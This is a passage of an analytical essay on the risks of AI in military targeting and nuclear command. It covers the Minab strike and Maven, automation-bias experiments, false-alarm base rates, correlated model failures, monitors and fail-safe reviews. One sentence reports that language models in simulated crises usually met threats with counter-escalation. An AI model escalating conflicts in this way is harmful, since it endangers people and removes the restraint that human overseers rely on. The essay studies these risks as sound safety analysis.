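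The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Members of Congress say that the investigating officer submitted an initial report in April and that Central Command has held it since then. An official told CNN that the delay occurred because the failures went back years and needed further investigation. For now, the claim that the intelligence was outdated is well supported by satellite images and several sets of sources. The claim of over-reliance on AI comes from unnamed officials describing the unreleased report.

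Nothing in these accounts suggests that a neural network misread a picture of the school, so Minab is not a known example of brittleness. It is more useful as an example of failed supervision. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice, as the crew that shot down the Tornado did. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. If staff approved targets partly because Maven had not flagged them, they made an error of omission. Palantir says that providing such warnings was not its job.

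But commanders bypassed alerts, which suggests that a better warning system would not have been enough by itself. Commanders who wanted targets quickly could have ignored its warnings too.

### How much time and staff reviewers had

It is hard to tell how long anyone spent reviewing the school as a target. Arquilla estimates in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that forces struck about 500 targets a day in the opening weeks of the war. That would allow just under three minutes per target if they were reviewed one at a time, around the clock, but many teams can work in parallel and prepare some targets in advance. The actual review could have been much longer or shorter.

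Before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to achieve with 20 people what had taken more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Kahn and colleagues. Much of the reduction probably came from automating routine work, such as moving data between systems, but it also leaves far fewer people who might know that a building has become a school. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also cut Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one, according to Politico reporting cited by Air Force Times.

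Supervisors also need to find out about errors afterwards to learn when a system is likely to fail. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that no one challenged, and AI that copies existing practice can speed up that kind of error.

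After Minab, the military completed two quick stages of damage assessment within a week. As of early July, it had not ordered the usual third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. A US official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. Other sources said Central Command had restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers, so people still choosing targets could not learn from them.

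### Experiments on automation bias

Investigators rarely study the occasions when people supervised a machine successfully, so accidents cannot show how common automation bias is. Experiments can include both successes and failures. Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's.

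After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant had only seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an aid then recommended an answer, and the participant could keep or change their original choice. The researchers randomly varied whether the aid was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished extensive testing and training or was still going through them, and whether its advice was right.

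Participants switched in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that the probability of switching was 19% for people least familiar with AI, 29% for those with moderate familiarity and 22% for those most familiar with it. They suggest that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. A half-trained AI was more persuasive than a half-trained human analyst, but participants trusted the human more when both had finished training.

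Switching could be the right choice, since some of the advice was right. Participants got only about 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would give 50%. People who can barely do a task have good reason to take advice, so the results probably apply more to novices than to trained operators.

Kahn and colleagues addressed this in 2025 by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and comparing them with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets switched in 14% of rounds with advice and the civilians in 23%. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the aid had finished extensive testing as when it had not, but whether the aid was an AI or a human made little difference. A good supervisor should behave roughly this way, because testing is a better reason for trust than the type of adviser. The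 civilians' switching rate hardly changed with either factor.

Kahn and colleagues measured harmful reliance in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide. Civilians switched to wrong advice from an AI in 9% of these rounds. The cadets made this error less often. Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but they acknowledge that the study cannot prove this.

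The cadets' skill at the task is another plausible explanation. They got 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, so they had more reason to trust their own answers. The civilians also took the test in 2022, before chatbots were common. A cadet answering a 12-minute survey for a little course credit is under much less pressure than an officer in combat. The result is encouraging for training, but it is weak evidence of how officers would perform in war.

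In both experiments, participants also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. In systems such as Maven, the software usually marks an object before an analyst reviews it. Seeing the machine's answer first may make it harder to form an independent view, in which case the experiments understate the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found the most effective designs prompt users to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations from the machine can backfire if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI.

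### Why rare errors are harder to catch

A very accurate system makes fewer errors, but the people supervising it may be more likely to miss them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Part of the reason is that deferring to a very accurate system is usually the right decision.

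Suppose an operator reviews 100,000 answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a vehicle is a missile launcher. The operator's own judgement is right 95% of the time and errs independently of the system's. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

| | System right 80% of the time | System right 99.9% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreements where the operator is right | 19,000 | 95 |
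| Disagreements where the system is right | 4,000 | 4,995 |
| Share where the operator is right | 83% | 1.9% |

An operator who doubts the less accurate system should usually act on that doubt, but the same operator, with the same judgement, is wrong in more than 98% of disagreements with the more accurate one. Overruling the more accurate system in every disagreement would correct 95 errors and introduce 4,995 new ones. The operator therefore learns to defer to the system, which is sensible on average but lets all 100 of its errors through.

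Better training alone does little to solve this. An operator who was right 99% of the time instead of 95% would still be wrong in about 91% of disagreements. A way to settle disagreements without relying on either side's general record would help more. If the operator could send all 5,090 disputed cases to a reliable third source, only five errors would remain. The sensors served as that source in 1979 and 1980. But checking takes time and spare staff, and saving those is one reason militaries adopt AI. The operator may also make the same errors as the system. A well-camouflaged launcher could fool both, leaving no disagreement to investigate.

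Rare errors also leave operators with little experience of failure. An analyst who reviews 50 outputs on each of 250 working days a year will see an error about once a month if the system fails once in 1,000 cases. If it fails once in a million, the average wait is 80 years. Most analysts would then finish their careers without seeing a real error, and would not know what one looks like. Exercises can add artificial errors to keep operators alert, but instructors can only include the kinds of failure they have thought of.

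Real nuclear attacks are so rare that a warning is more likely to be false than real, which favours an operator who doubts the machine. In routine targeting, by contrast, operators see thousands of correct outputs and learn to trust the system.

### When people are wrong and the machine is right

People make serious errors on their own, and a machine can sometimes correct them. In July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The system's recordings also showed that the airliner was climbing, while crew members had reported that it was descending towards the ship. Researchers call this mistake algorithm aversion, which means rejecting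 good advice because it comes from a machine. Training crews only to distrust automation would make it more common.

AI might also help with the false alarms that have troubled nuclear warning systems. Rautenbach (2022) argues in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* that machine learning could process intelligence much faster than human analysts and without their fear or anger. Agahi gives more specific examples. In 2024, Northrop Grumman, a defence contractor, was developing software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. Other software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for unusual readings that suggest a faulty sensor.

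Such checks could be valuable, particularly for equipment faults. Software would probably have easily spotted the random twos in 1980, and simple written rules might have been enough. It is less clear that a learned system would have recognised sunlight on clouds in 1983 if its training data contained no similar case. Machine learning can also produce false information that looks accurate. Rautenbach therefore recommends giving leaders more time to assess it, for example by moving away from launch on warning, the policy of keeping some weapons ready to fire as soon as an attack appears to be under way.

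A machine is most useful as a check when its errors differ from the operator's and someone can investigate disagreements. It does not have to be more accurate than the operator. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects with roughly 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Newer versions may be much better, but even the older one could draw attention to some objects an analyst had missed, provided the analyst still examined the image independently.

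Software could have done a similar check in Minab by comparing recent images of each target with its database description. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so developers don't supply them. According to The New Arab, one of CNN's sources said that a separate surveillance tool had already detected the changes at the school, but that the information never reached the targeting database.

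## What changes when the system holds command authority

A false alarm from a decision-support system wastes some of an officer's time. If the system holds command authority, the same alarm triggers an action unless someone stops it, and there may be no one who can. The danger then depends heavily on how many alarms are false. When the event is extremely rare, nearly all alarms are false, even with an excellent detector.

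### How often an alarm is real

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose the chance of a real nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. A warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. A million days would then bring, on average, 0.99 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones:

chance that an alarm is real = 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1%

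The system is right on 99.9% of days, yet only about one alarm in 1,000 is real.

For an alarm to be about as likely to be real as false, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in a million days, or one in about 2,700 years. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take three million days without a false alarm, or about 8,200 years. Running many copies at once would not shorten the test, because they would all be monitoring the same sky. Engineers could replay recorded sensor data, but 50 years of recordings cover only about 18,000 days.

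An assumed rate of one false alarm in 1,000 days is lower than the rate recorded for US warning systems from 1977 to 1983. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) lists between 43 and 255 low-level alarms a year, 999 in total, each of which operators investigated in a conference. A more serious conference followed if a second type of sensor seemed to confirm the first. This happened six times in the seven years, or about once every 14 months.

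The checks therefore filtered out more than 99% of the alarms, and software could run some of the same checks. But a system with authority to act on the remaining alarms would have a 97% chance of acting wrongly at least once in ten years, assuming the illustrative rate of one false alarm in 1,000 days.

### When it makes sense to act

An action is worth taking only if its expected benefit is greater than its expected harm. If P is the probability that the alarm is real, the rule is to act only if

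P × loss averted > (1 − P) × loss caused

The loss averted is the harm the action prevents if the attack is real, and the loss caused is the harm it does if the alarm is false. When P is 0.1%, the loss averted has to be about 1,000 times the loss caused.

A precaution that does little harm if the alarm is false, such as sending bomber crews to their aircraft, can pass this test even when the alarm is probably false. Peter Hayes's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026) describes a 2011 US instruction that sets different standards for different warnings. It accepts more false reports of short-range missiles in a war zone in return for speed, because troops there have little time to take cover. Warnings of an attack on the United States have to be unambiguous. The instruction allows operators to adjust the balance between detection and false reports but states that the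 potential for false ones "can never be eliminated".

Launching nuclear weapons is at the other extreme. A mistaken launch would start a nuclear war. Launching also does not stop the incoming missiles. A country whose submarines would survive an attack can retaliate afterwards, so launching immediately gains it only the difference between retaliating now and retaliating later. If that gain equals the harm of a mistaken launch, P has to be above 50%. If the gain is a tenth of the harm, P has to be above 91%, and the illustrative system could have no more than one false alarm in about 27,000 years.

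Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, compared four policies for responding to an apparent attack, including launching under attack and launching only after impact. They point out that the right choice depends partly on how reliable the warning is. Waiting for more information is often another option. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats this as a separate decision, in which an analyst can raise the alarm now or hold back until the situation is clearer. Waiting is valuable if a radar will soon be able to confirm what a satellite reported, but a system designed to respond at the first opportunity loses that benefit.

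### When the chance of an attack is unknown

The illustrative alarm is strong evidence. It is 990 times as likely on a day with an attack as on a day without one (0.99 ÷ 0.001), so it multiplies the odds of an attack by 990. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* builds its decision rule on this type of ratio. But the result depends on the odds before the alarm:

| Chance of a real attack that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
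| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |

No one knows which row applies. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett note in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* that the probability has received little scholarly attention. No nuclear-armed state has suffered a nuclear attack, so we cannot tell from the record whether the probability is one in a million or one in 100 million. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* recommends treating such a probability as a degree of belief, but warns that the figures may be "fuzzy" when little evidence supports them.

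For a single decision, a planner who is unsure can average the possible values, weighting each by how plausible it is. This average is very sensitive to small doubts. Suppose a planner is 99% sure that the daily chance is one in a million but allows a 1% chance that it is one in 100. The average is then about one in 10,000, and the chance that an alarm is real rises from 0.1% to 9%. Almost all of that 9% comes from the 1% doubt, for which the planner has no data.

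A similar doubt about the detector has the opposite effect. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If the chance of a flaw in the argument is much larger than the calculated figure, the figure is suspect. For example, engineers might calculate that a system raises a false alarm once in a million days. If there is a 1% chance that they are wrong and the true rate is one in 1,000, the average rate is about 11 in a million. An alarm is then real about 8% of the time, not 50%.

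A crisis makes an attack more likely, which makes an alarm more credible. But the adversary is also moving forces in ways that may be missing from the system's training data, so false alarms may become more common too. If the chance of attack and the false-alarm rate both rise a hundredfold, an alarm is still real only 0.1% of the time. A system that used the higher chance of attack but kept its peacetime false-alarm rate would put the figure at 9%.

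Procedures may also become looser in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues assume in their model that the United States and Russia require evidence from both satellites and radar when tensions are low, but accept either when tensions are high. According to Hayes, operators at the war-zone warning centres have to take two separate actions to release a missile report in peacetime, which prevents accidental releases. The site commander may reduce this to one action in a crisis.

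### Speed and irreversible action

According to Barrett and colleagues, leaders could have up to half an hour to decide after a warning of land-based missiles from another continent, but effectively no time if a submarine fired from close by. Their model treats the time needed to resolve a false alarm as random, with an exponential distribution. The chance that people have not yet identified the alarm as false when time runs out is

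e^(−time available ÷ average time needed)

If they need five minutes on average (an invented figure), 5% of false alarms are still unresolved after 15 minutes, 37% after five minutes and 82% after one minute.

If the system's decision stands unless an operator vetoes it, every alarm still unresolved when the time for a veto runs out leads to a launch. With one false alarm every 1,000 days, a mistaken launch would occur about once every seven years if the operator had five minutes to veto, and about once every 55 years with 15 minutes. The operator could prevent these launches by vetoing every unresolved alarm, but that would also cancel the response to many real attacks, so the military would gain very little by giving the system authority.

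More time for checking can therefore greatly reduce the risk of a mistaken launch. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, the median estimate of the risk that the United States or Russia launches in response to a false alarm is 0.9% a year. It falls to 0.3% if both countries credibly keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts. The absolute figures are very uncertain, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%, but the benefit of extra time does not depend on their exact values. AI could help by speeding up the checks, provided commanders don't use the time saved to act sooner. If it halved the average time needed, the share of false alarms still unresolved after five minutes would fall from 37% to 14%.

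Even in a support role, AI shapes decisions by selecting what people see. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* argues that a fast pace strengthens this influence because operators have less time to think. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, retired US general John Shanahan (2025) warns that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence, and that leaders may not know it did.

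Errors in most military work are reversible. A staff that discovers a bad supply plan can reroute the lorries. But no one can recall a ballistic missile after launch, and the other side may respond before anyone has found the mistake. Average accuracy is a reasonable measure for a system that plans supply, but for one that can launch missiles, the chance that it ever launches one by mistake matters more.

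### When copies of one model fail together

Imagine 100 air-defence batteries, each with its own crew. When a new type of aircraft appears, each crew has a 1% chance of mistaking it for a threat, independently of the others. On average one crew makes the mistake, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in a million. Now suppose all 100 batteries run the same neural network, which mistakes one new type in 100 for a threat. The average number of mistakes is the same, but there is a 1% chance that every battery makes the mistake at once. A test that measured only average accuracy would rate the two arrangements equally.

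Real crews share training and procedures, as the Patriot crews did in 2003, so they are not fully independent, but they differ more than identical copies of a program do. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call the loss of this variety "algorithmic monoculture". When everyone relies on the same models, fewer people can notice what the models miss.

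Common causes also weaken the usual protection against false alarms, requiring two sensors to agree. Suppose a satellite and a radar each raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both do so on the same day only once in a million days. At that rate, a joint alarm is about as likely to be real as false, even though neither sensor has improved. But if one false alarm in ten has a cause that affects both sensors, joint false alarms occur about once in 10,000 days, and only about 1% of joint alarms are real. Using one neural network to interpret both sensors' data could easily create such a cause.

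*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes an airliner flying out of Miami that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the seals off all three newly installed oil plugs. Having three engines protected the aircraft against random failures but not against the same maintenance error in each. The paper adds that backups do not protect against design errors either, and that most software accidents come from a mistaken idea of what the software should do.

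### Single points of failure

Human subordinates can stop some bad orders from spreading. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes a military as a network in which each level breaks an order into smaller ones and passes them down. Officers and soldiers normally obey, but they can question an order that does not fit what they see, delay a reckless one or refuse one that is plainly unlawful. If perfectly obedient software replaces them, a corrupted order can pass through the whole force without resistance.

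This replacement has begun at the lowest level. In the US Air Force's "loyal wingman" concept, one piloted aircraft directs several drones that take the place of human wingmen. The next step is a lead drone that receives a general objective, such as suppressing air defences, and divides the work among a swarm. Torges argues that the process could continue upwards until only one person is left at the top. The risk rises well before then, because it depends on how few people or systems control a decisive share of the force. A hacker, a coup plotter or a faulty AI would need to take over only those few.

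Torges proposes three types of safeguard, based on how nuclear states have handled a similar concentration of power. They offer unequal protection against brittleness:

- **Integrity of command** means that the force acts only on genuine orders, for example by using cryptography to authenticate them. This stops a forged order, but a mistaken order from an authorised AI system would pass every check.
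- **Containment** limits how much of the force one person or system can reach, and avoids a vulnerability that they all share. If four different models each controlled 25 of the 100 batteries, a flaw in one model would affect only 25. But different models can still fail on the same input, as they did in Humanity's First Exam.
- **Soundness of command** means checking the order itself, by requiring a second party to agree or by allowing subordinates to refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality. This is the most direct protection against a bad order from a working system. Torges expects commanders to resist it because it limits their own power.

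Torges's argument is conceptual, and he does not estimate how often subordinates stop bad orders. He may also overstate current safety when he writes that no single mistake or illegal order can cause catastrophe in today's militaries. In the United States, one person can order the use of nuclear weapons, and Torges himself describes nuclear command as overwhelming force controlled by a handful of people. Still, he identifies a risk that tests of individual systems would miss. Each system might make fewer errors than the person it replaced, while the force as a whole lost its ability to contain the errors that remained.

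### When opposing systems react to each other

An adversary's systems also respond to a system's actions. Suppose country A raises its readiness by one step after a false alarm. Country B's system responds to each step by A with 0.8 of a step, and A's system responds to each step by B with 1.5 steps. Each rise by A is then 1.2 times its previous one (0.8 × 1.5), so after ten exchanges A's latest rise is about six times the first. If A's system responded with 1.1 steps instead, each rise would be 0.88 times the previous one, and the escalation would gradually die out.

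Country B's system is the same in both cases, and it always responds with less than it receives. Its engineers could test it thoroughly and still not know whether it would be stable, because that depends on A's system, which is secret and may change. If ten exchanges take a day each, diplomats have more than a week to intervene, but if they take a second each, they are over before anyone can intervene. Real crises are much more complicated than this, and people escalate them too. In Payne's simulated crises, language models usually met threats with counter-escalation, which suggests that it isn't safe to assume automated systems will show restraint.

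A third party could start the process deliberately. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) describes a false news report in 2016 that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was also a nuclear state. Israel's defence ministry then denied the report. The mistake didn't require AI, and it did little harm because there was time for a denial. Johnson argues that AI makes such deception cheaper and easier by helping outsiders attack warning systems and by distorting the information leaders rely on.

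Shanahan sees a similar danger within one country's forces. When several AI models feed into one another, a small error in one can grow as it passes through the rest.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

Scholars have long disagreed about whether any organisation can run such systems safely. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* explains that the theory depends on two properties of a system, complex interactions and tight coupling. When interactions are complex, small failures can combine in ways that no one expected and operators cannot understand in time. When a system is tightly coupled, one failure quickly causes others because the parts have little slack or delay between them. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually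 have a serious accident, even if everyone does their job well. His chart puts military early warning and nuclear weapons accidents in this category.

Four failures combined at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. In other accidents, no part fails. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, describes a US Navy pilot who aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile as part of a planned test. An antenna blocked the dummy's path, so the software substituted a live missile that was in a better position. The pilot had followed instructions, and the software had done what its designers intended.

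AI could make both properties worse. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that giving AI components a larger role makes a system harder for its operators to understand. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites Maas, who also points to competitive pressure between developers and the speed at which AI systems interact.

High-reliability theory is more optimistic. Its supporters studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power grids, and concluded that well-run organisations can operate dangerous technology with very few accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the main features of these organisations, including backup systems, authority for the people closest to a problem, a strong safety culture, constant training and learning from near misses. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) argues that in high-risk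 uses, the people and the AI together have to work as a high-reliability organisation.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared both theories with the history of US nuclear weapons in *The limits of safety* (1993). His cases include the Cuban missile crisis and the 1968 crash of a US bomber near Thule. He found that backups, discipline and learning from mistakes had not made the arsenal safe. A later abstract, *Limits of safety*, gives three reasons. Extra safety devices often introduced hidden common causes of failure, tight coupling spread failures quickly, and groups within the organisations protected their own interests instead of learning from near accidents. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) used a simulation to test Sagan's related claim that adding guards can make a site less secure. The results supported two of the three mechanisms he had proposed for this effect.

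None of these near accidents led to a nuclear war, so the evidence can be read in more than one way. The Hudson Institute cites what Sagan called "the catch 22 of close calls", meaning that the same incident can suggest that the safeguards worked or that they nearly failed. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage in which Sagan writes that the military performed worse than people knew at the time but better than anyone should have expected.

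Dulac and colleagues criticise both theories. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately kept aircraft and sectors apart, which means it is not tightly coupled. The carriers in the studies were operating in peacetime and could delay landings in bad weather. These cases are therefore weak evidence about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. They also argue that Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered backups almost the only way to improve safety. Engineers can also simplify a system, separate its parts or remove a hazard.

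Normal accident theory predicts that an AI system with authority over nuclear forces will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its operators are. The theory gives no date or rate, so even a century without an accident would not refute it. High-reliability theory allows for safe operation, but giving the system command authority would remove several conditions the theory requires. The people closest to the problem could no longer act on their own judgement, and the system would have few real warnings to learn from. The theory's supporters also said that people in high-reliability organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", but no one understands a large neural network that well.

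The theories differ more on a limited role, such as using AI to check warnings from existing sensors. Under high-reliability theory, the AI would be a useful backup, while under normal accident theory it would be another part that can interact with the rest of the system in unexpected ways. As in the two-sensor calculation, the value of the check depends largely on how often the AI would be wrong for the same reason as the sensors.

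## Engineering limits and the dispute over what role AI should have

Engineers who cannot predict a failure can still limit the damage it does. They can restrict the conditions in which a system acts, give it a simple rule to fall back on, check its output against sensors that fail for different reasons, and review the whole arrangement periodically. These measures work well against some failures and poorly against others, which is one reason analysts disagree about AI's role in nuclear command. Their proposals range from a moratorium on neural networks to a machine that would order retaliation by itself.

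### Operating envelopes

An operating envelope is the set of conditions in which a buyer has accepted a system for use. It limits damage only if something outside the network enforces it. For a target recogniser, the envelope might specify one type of sensor, a viewing angle between 30 and 60 degrees, and a minimum visibility. A small separate program reads these values from the aircraft's instruments and blocks the recogniser's output if any value is outside the envelope, regardless of the recogniser's confidence. Such a monitor could have caught the failure of the Air Force's 2021 prototype, because changes of sensor and angle are easy to measure.

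A monitor cannot detect a change that no one listed or that no instrument measures, such as a new kind of camouflage. Suppose a recogniser is wrong on 0.1% of cases inside its envelope and 20% of cases outside it, and that half the cases in a war fall outside. Without a monitor, it is wrong 10% of the time. A monitor that blocks nine in ten of the outside cases cuts the error rate among the remaining answers to 1.9%, which is about a fifth of the unmonitored rate but still 19 times the rate the buyer saw in testing.

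A longer list of conditions catches more changes but also switches the system off more often. If the envelope has ten independent conditions and each holds 95% of the time, all ten hold about 60% of the time. If each holds only 80% of the time in a war, the system is available in about one case in nine. Commanders who bought it for the war would be tempted to widen the envelope or override the monitor, much as commanders bypassed the alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike.

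For some networks, engineers can also prove that small changes to an image will not change its label. They calculate how far the gap between the top two scores can shrink as the image changes. If the gap is 3 and shrinks by at most 0.5 for each unit of change, no image less than 6 units away can get a different label, even if an attacker searches for one. But the proof does not show that the label is correct, so a combine harvester that the network labels "launcher" can have the same guarantee. The guarantee also covers only small changes, and an overhead view of a real launcher would probably be much more than 6 units from an oblique one.

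### Fallbacks and independent sensors

A monitor that blocks an output needs a replacement for it. Suppose a neural network flies a drone near a neutral country's border, and a simple written rule takes over to turn the drone back if it gets too close. If the drone flies at 250 metres per second, needs 2 kilometres to turn and takes half a second to respond, the rule must take over at least 2,125 metres from the border. The drone then stays out however badly the network behaves, provided the drone's navigation and controls work. Engineers have to check only the rule and the turning distance.

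This works because the border is a line on a map and turning back is safe. Much of command has no such safe default. A missile-warning system that defaults to "no attack" will miss a real one, and one that defaults to "attack" will raise a false alarm. The best fallback is probably to give officers the raw sensor data and the output of the existing rule-based software, but the officers have to be able to use them. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, treats the ability to carry on competently without the AI as one mark of a lower-risk use. Staff cuts can remove that ability. An army corps that uses Maven in place of a much larger staff could not quickly return to working by hand.

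Independent sensors help when they fail for different reasons. For example, sunlight on clouds can look like a missile plume to an infrared satellite, but it would not fool a ground radar. Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, uses the 1979 false alarm to show how this protection can fail. He argues that an AI that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the training tape for an attack, because a realistic tape contains everything the sensors would report during a real one.

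Whether AI would detect a false alarm depends on where it gets its data. Software that read only the command-centre computers would probably have been fooled, but software with its own connection to the sensors could have noticed that the two disagreed, as the officers did. So the data from different sensors should also travel by separate routes. Even then, a second sensor is useful only if it reports in time, which the ground radars could not have done for Petrov.

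Lin also recommends ways to undo the worst result without relying on the AI. For example, he says that an AI able to launch missiles would be less dangerous if someone could disable a missile after an accidental launch, though he does not suggest building such a system. A disabling signal would create a new risk, because an enemy who learned to imitate it could stop a launch that the president had ordered.

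Changing the weapons themselves may do more than changing the software. Lin points out that a country without vulnerable silo-based missiles would not have to launch on warning to save them. A false alarm would then be less dangerous, whether it came from a person, a faulty chip or a neural network. He takes no position on whether the United States should give up its silos.

### Fail-safe reviews

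A nuclear fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent check of whether nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for all countries with nuclear weapons to carry out a new generation of these reviews that covers AI. Because a review covers the whole system, it can reveal problems that tests of single components miss, such as two supposedly independent sensors relying on the same neural network to interpret their data.

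With AI, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reviewers may no longer be able to assume, as they did in earlier reviews, that systems behave largely as designed, that testers can adequately validate them, or that human judgment remains central. Few people have the knowledge to replace those assumptions with better ones, because the builders of leading AI models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

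The number of systems is another obstacle. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, according to Shanahan. A hundred systems form 4,950 pairs. Most pairs probably never exchange data, but reviewers have to find out which do, and then examine the intelligence and conventional systems that feed into them. Shanahan considers exercises and wargames essential for this work but insufficient, because no current simulation captures the whole enterprise in a real crisis.

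Reviews also go out of date. If engineers retrain a model every three months, a review held every five years can fall up to 20 versions behind. A government could require a new review after each important change, but it would then have to decide which changes are important, and even routine retraining might count.

### The argument from unpredictability

None of these measures covers every failure that engineers have not foreseen. A common argument for keeping AI out of command goes as follows:

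1. No one can predict when a deep learning system will fail.
2. In nuclear command, the cost of a failure has no limit.
3. Such a system should therefore not hold command.

Engineers can often estimate average accuracy in familiar conditions, and sometimes in new ones, so the claim about prediction is too broad. But they usually cannot tell which unfamiliar cases will cause a failure, or estimate a useful upper limit on the failure rate in a situation unlike any they have tested. A nuclear crisis is that kind of situation, so this narrower claim is enough for the argument.

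The strongest reply is that people are unpredictable too. No one has seen how a president would behave with ten minutes to respond to a real attack. Petrov believed that another officer on his shift would probably have passed on the false warning, and the crew of the *Vincennes* rejected a correct identification from their own system. Unpredictability alone would disqualify every human commander, so the machine should be compared with the people who would otherwise decide.

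The historical record cannot settle that comparison. In the 66 years since the moon set off the radar at Thule, no false alarm has led to a nuclear launch. By the rule of three, this shows only that the risk is below about 4.5% a year, assuming the risk was the same every year. An AI commander would start with no record. To show that its risk was no higher than 0.9% a year, the median estimate by Barrett and colleagues for the United States and Russia, it would have to run for about 330 years without a mistaken launch or any retraining.

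AI also has disadvantages compared with human leaders. An opponent can practise deceptions on a stolen copy of a model but has no equivalent way to rehearse against a president, and identical copies of a model fail in the same situations. People can also draw on knowledge that the sensors don't provide, as Petrov did. A language model might do the same, but its errors are harder to anticipate.

Machines have some advantages over people, since they do not get tired or panic. Lin replies that fear can be useful, because people with no real fear of nuclear war are probably the wrong ones to decide on it. He also wants room for wisdom, compassion and mercy. Shanahan goes further and says that machines cannot replicate human abilities such as causal reasoning and common sense. That claim is too strong, at least for causal reasoning, given GPT-6 Astra's success at finding causes, and the argument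 does not need it.

Treating a loss as infinite creates a different problem, because any chance of it, however small, then gives an infinite expected loss. A human commander with a one-in-a-million chance of starting a nuclear war would look as bad as a machine with a one-in-ten chance. It is better to treat the loss as enormous and irreversible but finite, so that the probabilities matter. If a nuclear war would kill 500 million people, an extra 0.1% chance of war each year means an average of 500,000 extra deaths a year. Saving staff or a few minutes could not justify that. A large enough benefit would probably have to come from lowering the risk of nuclear war itself.

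Even a machine as reliable as people should not automatically be put in command, because people can use it as a check instead. Suppose officers would mistake one false alarm in 100 for a real attack, and a program would mistake one in ten. If their errors are independent and a warning goes forward only when both accept it, one false alarm in 1,000 gets through. Adding the program therefore cuts the number of false alarms that get through tenfold, even though it is much worse than the officers at recognizing them. In practice their errors would overlap, which would reduce this benefit, and requiring both to agree would also lead to more real attacks being dismissed. Dismissing a real attack matters less for a country whose submarines could retaliate later.

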